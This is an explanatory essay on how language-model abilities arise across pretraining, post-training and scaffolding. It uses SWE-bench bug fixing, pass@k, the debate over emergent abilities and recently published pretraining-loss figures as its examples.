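# Where the abilities of language models come from: pretraining, later training and scaffolding

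## The parts of a language-model system

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Developers build chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude around a language model, and they do so in stages. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict a very large body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. The developers then run the model inside ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that supplies tools and manages the model's input.

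Somewhere in these stages, the system gains abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as fixing bugs in large programs. People call such abilities emergent, and they disagree about which stage they come from. Bug fixing is a good example to follow through the stages because software tests show whether a fix worked.

### A bug to fix

The standard version of the task comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each problem starts with an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, which averages about 195 words. The model gets the issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The programmers who originally resolved these issues changed about 33 lines per issue.

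The grader applies the model's patch and runs the project's tests, without comparing the patch with the human one. At least one test that failed before must now pass, and a median of 51 further tests check that the patch broke nothing else. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 60.4% for its model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human programmers are known to have solved. The two figures come from different sets, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress. Researchers have since moved on to longer and harder collections, including SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer, which the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes.

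### Pretraining and the base model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the developers feed the model text, compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly so that this token gets a higher probability next time. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

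Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of training a model family, which gives an idea of the relative sizes of the stages. Their 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering (a step called midtraining), then 100 billion tokens that taught it to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about another nine days. A short stage could still change the model's abilities a great deal, so these times are a poor guide to where ability comes from.

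The usual measure of how well pretraining has gone is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss. It is the model's average surprise per token on text that it did not train on:

log-perplexity = average of −log p(token given the preceding text)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) also uses to explain the measure, the three surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They add up to 2.30, an average of about 0.77. A lower average is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. The token at 0.25 contributes more than half of the total, so a few bad guesses can outweigh many good ones. Raising e to the power 0.77 gives the perplexity, about 2.15, which means the model's uncertainty was on average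 equivalent to a choice between roughly two equally likely tokens.

Log-perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, so comparisons between models need the same text. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for 13 of its base models, all measured on one fixed sample of its own code (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Anthropic has also released loss figures. Log-perplexity measures only prediction, so a model's score on code doesn't show whether it can fix a bug.

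A base model, which has had only pretraining, responds to the bug report by predicting the text that would follow it. On the internet, that text is often another user's comment or a maintainer's request for the version number. Either would be a good prediction, but neither would fix the bug. Jimenez and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their task to off-the-shelf CodeLlama models, which Meta had trained for programming. The models could not follow the detailed instructions and typically returned placeholder text or unrelated code.

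That failure does not show that the model lacks the ability. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that a simple template around the request is enough to get answers from base models consistently. Showing the model a few solved examples first also works, because they make an answer the most likely continuation of the text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put three question-and-answer pairs before the real question, since base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation, and in these cases it does not change the model's parameters.

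### Post-training

Developers normally want a model that answers without such coaxing. The simplest way to get one is fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples of the desired behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned two CodeLlama models on issues and human-written patches from 37 other projects. The larger model learned the form of a patch faster than it learned to repair code. Its patches could be applied to the code 54% of the time, against 43% for Claude 2, but it resolved only 0.7% of the issues, against Claude 2's 2%.

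Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two coding models and found that the two versions mostly solved the same problems. Where they differed, the base models were better at filling a gap in the middle of existing code, while the tuned models were better at completing code from a description or a partial program.

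Yang and colleagues trained a model more fully for the bug-fixing task. They started from Qwen 2.5-72B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to predict text on about 150 billion more tokens of GitHub issues, code changes and synthetic examples of reasoning, leaving out every project that appears in the test. They too call this mid-training. It is hard to classify as pretraining or post-training because it applies the method of pretraining to material chosen for a particular task. Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of making the base model, even though they deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into it. A "base model" in recent work may therefore have already been trained on much of what post-training used to teach.

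The next stage fine-tuned the model on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1, including its reasoning. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model learns from its own attempts. The model wrote ten patches for each problem, and software ran the tests on every patch. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training then made patches that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

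If every attempt at a problem fails, they all score exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Yang and colleagues therefore at first set aside any problem on which all 16 attempts had failed, and brought such problems back as the model improved. RLVR needs the model to succeed occasionally, which is one reason researchers dispute whether it adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

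### Counting attempts

That dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fixes a particular bug in 2% of attempts (p = 0.02), a single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. With the 16 screening attempts in the Kimi-Dev recipe, all of them would fail about 72% of the time, and the model would then seem unable to fix the bug.

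In practice p is unknown, so pass@k has to be estimated. Putting the share of successful attempts into the formula in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average. With two attempts and a true p of 0.5, for example, pass@2 is 0.75, but these estimates average 0.625. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that avoids this bias. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that k attempts picked at random from the 200 would include at least one success. A benchmark score is the average of this figure over all the problems.

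Benefiting from a high pass@k also requires a way to recognise the correct attempt. On a set of 164 short programming problems, the best model that Chen and colleagues built solved 37.7% with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts when the researchers used the real tests to pick a correct one. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from the extra attempts was lost.

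### Writing out the reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can use what it has already written. When fixing a bug, it might write down what a function should return, trace a wrong value back to the line that produced it, and reject its first idea for a fix before writing the patch. A model that has to start the patch immediately doesn't have that text to use.

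Some of this comes from prompting and some from training. In the Kimi-Dev work, the model learned from DeepSeek R1's examples to analyse a problem and consider alternatives. During reinforcement learning, its answers grew longer as its success rate rose, though this doesn't show how much the extra length contributed. Ettinger and colleagues made two models from one base. The Think version writes out its reasoning, while the Instruct version answers directly, for ordinary chat and for cases where speed matters. Models can also do some reasoning without writing it out, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with better pretraining can do more this way.

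### The scaffold

Even a fully trained model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself, and 438,000 lines of code are generally more than it can read at once. The scaffold is the software that carries out actions for the model and manages what it reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory, and the user's request. The model replies either with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or with a final message, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the scaffold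 replaces it with a shorter version.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking results. A failure in any of them can look like a failure of the model. In the original SWE-bench experiments, a keyword search picked the files to show the model. At one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the cases, so greater programming skill would not have helped the model much in those cases.

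Scaffolds also differ in how many decisions they leave to the model. The kind of agent Bolin describes lets the model choose each step, while a fixed workflow sets the steps in advance. Yang and colleagues used a fixed workflow whose steps were to find the right file, edit it and write tests for the repair. For each issue, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests, and the software discarded any test that did not fail on the original code. It then ran every patch against the remaining tests and submitted the one that repaired the most failures while keeping the most working behaviour intact. Going from one patch and one test to 40 of each raised the success rate from 48.0% to 60.4%, with no change to the model's parameters.

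### Three answers

On one view, pretraining supplies the ability to fix the bug, and everything later draws it out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he calls most other methods ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. In Raschka's layered version, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the scaffold lets the model apply it.

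The second answer is that post-training adds abilities that no prompt could have drawn out of the base model. The third is that the ability belongs to the whole system. Guo and colleagues argue similarly that an agent's quality emerges from the interaction of model, scaffold, task and evaluation method.

The workable test of a model's knowledge, skill or ability is what it can do under stated conditions. These words can cause confusion because they suggest something one could find by looking inside the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as measurable behaviour that stays above a set baseline across a range of questions and prompts and survives small changes of wording. It calls an ability latent if prompting or similar steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a limit on computation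 and considers the probability of success within it. The limit matters a good deal because a model that fixes a bug once in fifty attempts will probably fail if allowed one attempt, but will probably succeed if allowed a hundred and given a test to pick out the attempt that worked.

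## What counts as an emergent ability

People use the word "emergent" for several different claims about how an ability arrived. Most uses go back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", in which a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind. Recent accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still start from this definition.

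### The original jumps

Wei and colleagues measured a model's scale mainly by its number of parameters and by the computation used to train it, counted in arithmetic operations. Their graphs plot each model's accuracy against its training computation, with each step along the horizontal axis marking a tenfold increase. For an emergent ability, accuracy stays at the level of random guessing as computation increases and then rises sharply, which the smaller models' results gave no reason to expect.

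One proposed example is arithmetic. The models saw two solved problems and then had to add or subtract three-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so these figures can't show how quickly accuracy rose between them.

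Another example is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. In three families of models, those with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Model developers misjudged some of these curves. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 still scored at chance with 175 billion parameters when given one solved example. Its developers suspected the architecture was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

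The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) were close to chance. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate their effects. A threshold of 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 on a particular addition test is therefore weak evidence of how hard addition is for language models in general.

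### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Their argument starts from the fact that a model's loss on each token usually falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose that it follows a power law in the number of parameters N, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

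loss per token = (N/c)^α

Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has n tokens and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct answer is

accuracy = p^n

With ten tokens, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts accuracy from about 11% to about 60%.

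| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the middle column stays near zero for several rows and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.50 the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

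The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than p^n predicts, so the real curve should be somewhat less steep than the one in the table.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, as earlier researchers had found. The improvement became gradual when the team rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models had an accuracy above zero.

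They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the original examples came. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent there appeared under just two of its 39 preferred metrics. These were exact string match, which is the case in the table, and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families also make nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few of those would probably show a jump by chance.

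Multiple choice needs a slightly different explanation, since the answer may be a single token, with nothing to compound across tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form in which a hidden score z rises slowly with scale s, for instance as z = a log s + b, but the benchmark records only whether z has passed a threshold. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete in training, whose jumps get a little higher each week but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain in a short time. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created such a jump by taking a family of image-reconstruction networks that improved smoothly and counting only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

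SWE-bench tests bug fixes the same way. A patch with one wrong line out of 33 can fail the tests and score the same as an empty file. A sudden rise in SWE-bench scores would therefore be weak evidence of a sudden change in the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to some of the abilities that others had called emergent, and say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Their evidence is strongest for arithmetic, where they had the models' outputs and could rescore them. For several other model families, they had only the published scores.

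### The whole answer and the point of the jump

Wei and colleagues had already found part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved as small models got larger, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The disagreement is over how much that matters.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that scores that give partial credit can rise smoothly, but points out that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and the same goes for a patch that almost works. On this view, p^n explains why the jump happens, but the jump in usefulness is still real. That seems right to me, though a jump in usefulness doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

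To predict the jump with the formula, a forecaster has to know how many steps a task has and how likely the model is to get each one right. Windows on Theory points out that for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide the work into simple steps, especially before anyone has solved the task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Wei adds that even the loss has a large kink on one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

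### Tasks that wait for a threshold

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the best evidence that some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

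On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps, improved earlier, but this had little to do with knowing the answers. The score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while one that is confident and wrong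 scores much worse. A model can therefore improve its score just by learning to spread its probability more evenly. Before the threshold, no model scored better than 0.75.

This result also explains why jumps appear at particular model sizes. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, N₀ is a constant and α is now positive. If an ability needs the loss to fall below η, it appears when N passes N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). More text can lower the loss too, so a smaller model can cross the same threshold. Du and colleagues mention LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

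"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposes calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The paper's loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to its text and tokenizer. The paper also does not rescore the mathematics problems with continuous measures, so errors compounding across steps could still explain the two curves for those problems.

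### Luck in training

Researchers usually train one model of each size, which can make a gradual change look sudden. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Most runs either learned to handle the longer numbers or failed badly, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher with one run per size could easily have seen a sudden jump from failure to success.

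The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. So for a single model the difference between the groups is real, even though the odds of success change smoothly with model size.

They found something similar in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They randomly reset the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times and continued training each copy on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while the others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model performed around chance or better. This experiment mostly tests whether models learn the answer format, which may also explain some of the original MMLU jumps. Learning the format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' threshold,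 though, because their models improved steadily from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

### Forecasting scores from computation

Wei's post left open whether anyone could predict benchmark scores from smaller models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, showed that this is often possible. The team, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they found that

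−log Q = A / C^α

where C is the training computation, A and α are positive constants for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero.

This smooth law can produce what looks like a jump in accuracy. Suppose accuracy Q starts at 1% and each tenfold increase in computation halves −log Q. Accuracy then rises from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The law has the same form as the compounding formula, because −log(p^n) is n times the loss per token, which follows a power law. Krajewski and colleagues do not claim that compounding is the mechanism, and other explanations could fit the same curve.

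They fitted the law to smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged about 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy, as earlier researchers had done, gave errors about three times as large.

However, the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, and the forecasts became reliable only past a certain amount of computation, which differed between tasks. The method can therefore predict how fast a score will rise once it has started rising, but not when it will start. The results also depended on the training data, since models trained only on general web text stayed at chance on code and mathematics. The experiments covered only pretraining, so they do not show whether later training would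 follow the same law.

### A simpler description inside

In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, emergence has a stricter meaning. Krakauer and colleagues say a system has an emergent property when a few large-scale variables can be used to describe and predict its behaviour, ignoring most of the small-scale detail. An engineer can use the pressure and mass of water to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. The change that makes such a description possible does not have to be sudden.

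Krakauer and colleagues count a new ability as emergent only if there is evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally. For example, it might have formed a compressed representation that it uses to solve the task, or a small set of new building blocks that it can reuse on other tasks. They note that a computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds its last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent. A calculator's many abilities aren't emergent either, because engineers built them in.

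Krakauer and colleagues give OthelloGPT as a possible example in a language model. Researchers trained this small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet found a representation of the board inside it. This would not count as emergent under the 2022 definition because it didn't involve an increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about it even under their own definition, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

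Researchers have to intervene on an internal mechanism to show that a model relies on it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* with Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The rise came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

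At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, stopped spreading their attention roughly evenly and focused on the previous token or the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap into the version of the model saved just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. This is close to the evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since a few readable patterns account for the new behaviour, but the models are small and the tasks are much simpler than fixing a bug.

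### Four senses of the word

Researchers have also used "emergent" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained into a model, and for anything a model learned from its pretraining data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes both from a list by Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni. For today's systems, with their post-training and scaffolds, it helps to separate four senses:

- **Unpredicted:** nobody could have forecast the ability from smaller models.
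- **Untrained:** nobody trained the model for it directly.
- **Post-trained:** the base model lacks it, and the model has it after post-training.
- **Scaffolded:** the model shows it only when it runs inside a scaffold.

Whether an ability is emergent in the unpredicted sense depends partly on the forecaster, so an ability can stop being emergent when someone finds a better way to predict it. The untrained sense is hard to apply without knowing what was in the training data, which developers rarely publish. Midtraining on instructions and written-out reasoning makes this sense even harder to apply.

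An ability can be emergent in some senses but not others, as GPT-3's addition shows. It was emergent in the unpredicted sense when scored by exact match. It was probably also emergent in the untrained sense, since the model had learned only to predict text, though that text may well have contained sums. It was not emergent in the post-trained sense, because GPT-3 could add with a few examples in its prompt and no further training.

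Wei and colleagues also report that when researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, this began to help at 40 million parameters. GPT-3 had needed 175 billion, over 4,000 times as many, to add four- and five-digit numbers from examples in a prompt. The fine-tuned ability does not meet the untrained test, because the researchers taught it directly, but it is a good candidate for the post-trained sense. If a scaffold gives a model a calculator, the system can add even when the model cannot.

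| Sense | Adding numbers | Fixing a reported bug |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted | Yes for GPT-3 under exact-match scoring, much less so with partial credit | Unclear, since all-or-nothing tests can make steady progress look sudden |
| Untrained | Probably for GPT-3, but not for the fine-tuned LaMDA | No for Kimi-Dev, whose developers trained it on issues and test results |
| Post-trained | No for GPT-3, plausibly yes for the small LaMDA | Depends on the prompt and the number of attempts |
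| Scaffolded | Only if the model needs a calculator | Often yes for finding the fault in a large project, no for repairing a short function already in the prompt |

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt taken together. For an agent, the list should also include the scaffold and the number of attempts. If the base model rarely succeeds at a task and is given only one try, post-training that makes it succeed reliably will look like it added a new ability.

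## How much of a model's ability its pretraining loss explains

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their main models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. These figures can be used to test Jakub Pachocki's view that the later stages mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If he is right, a model's loss should be a fairly good guide to what the finished system can do. This holds for some pairs of models, but in other pairs the losses are nearly identical and the finished systems are more than a year of progress apart.

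### Prediction as compression

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, a program that stores text in fewer bits. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor, because a program that gives a high probability to the next token can use a short code for it. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token takes one bit at a probability of 0.5 and two at 0.25. Dividing log-perplexity by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the average number of bits per token.

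Pretraining loss can be connected with intelligence because almost any kind of understanding helps a model predict some text. Grammar helps it predict the next word of an ordinary sentence, and working out what a function is for helps it predict the function's last line. Some evidence for the connection predates OpenAI's post. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted the average benchmark scores of a range of models against the bits they needed per character of text, and fitted a straight line. Raschka also finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still correlates with how good models seem in real use, even though it doesn't measure performance on any task.

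Pachocki also has practical reasons for using loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' figures, lists them. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling the way benchmarks do. It may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Because of this proposal, much of the discussion is about how loss could mislead.

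overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures, which are a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A log-perplexity of 0.693 equals one bit per token, so a model in that range would be about as uncertain about each token, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss.

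| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 1.06 | 2.08 |

These small differences compound over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.91 assigns a typical stretch of 100 tokens a probability of about e^−91. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns it about e^−76, which is roughly three million times higher.

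The average loss does not show which predictions improved, though. Suppose a bug is a single wrong token, a "less than" sign that should be "less than or equal to". If a new model gives the right sign a probability of 0.5 where the old one gave it 0.1, the loss on that token falls by log 5, or about 1.6. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, this lowers the average by 0.0016, too little to notice on a chart. A model could lower the average much more by getting slightly better at guessing variable names.

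OpenAI measured the loss on base models, but the system that did the new mathematics in Pachocki's list had been trained further and had room to write out long arguments. The figure of 0.76 therefore identifies the base model inside that system, but doesn't show how much of the achievement came from the base model.

### Which ability at which loss

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis. The remark seems fair, because Du and colleagues found their threshold for exam questions, described in the previous section, after training the models. Pachocki himself forecasts that something transformative will appear in the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but he doesn't say what.

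Benchmark scores are hard to predict from pretraining loss partly because of how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in computing a score from a model's likelihoods weakens the statistical relationship with the original likelihoods. In a hypothetical question with four options, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to the wrong ones, so it gets the question right. A better-trained model assigns 0.40 to the right answer, which gives it a lower loss, but it assigns 0.45 to one of the wrong answers and so gets the question wrong. Scores over thousands of questions even out many such cases, but a forecaster who knows only the loss still doesn't know how the probability is divided among the wrong answers.

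An ability can therefore be emergent in the previous section's sense of "unpredicted" even if it comes entirely from pretraining. Yudkowsky's point is only about predicting abilities, not about where they come from.

### The shape of OpenAI's curve

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The fit, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. In it, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten.

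Most of the decline in the slow period came at its start, with a drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within a few months. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was at 0.904, and o3, from April 2025, was at 0.902. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

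That conclusion relies on the flat stretch being real, and there are a few reasons for doubt. One is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's surprise averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 still has a total of 910, but its average rises to 0.958, which makes it look worse.

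So if nobody corrected for it, the change to longer tokens could have hidden some real improvement around 2024, and post-training would deserve less credit than Mowshowitz gives it. Tokenizers seem less likely to explain the fall in 2026, because that would require another change, this time towards shorter tokens. The usual correction is to divide the total surprise by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

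OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of unseen text is small. Since every model was tested on the same text, some of the error probably cancels when the models are compared, and a fall of 0.15 is unlikely to be noise. A gap of 0.002, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3, is too small to be meaningful.

The text is also OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, because developers have been training recent models with more emphasis on code. Some of the acceleration would then come from that emphasis and not from better prediction in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it's possible. The best evidence is in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, though it comes from other companies' models. He measured their perplexity on code, web text and a miscellaneous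 mixture, and the results correlated strongly. That makes it less likely that code gives a very distorted picture, but he could not run OpenAI's models to check directly.

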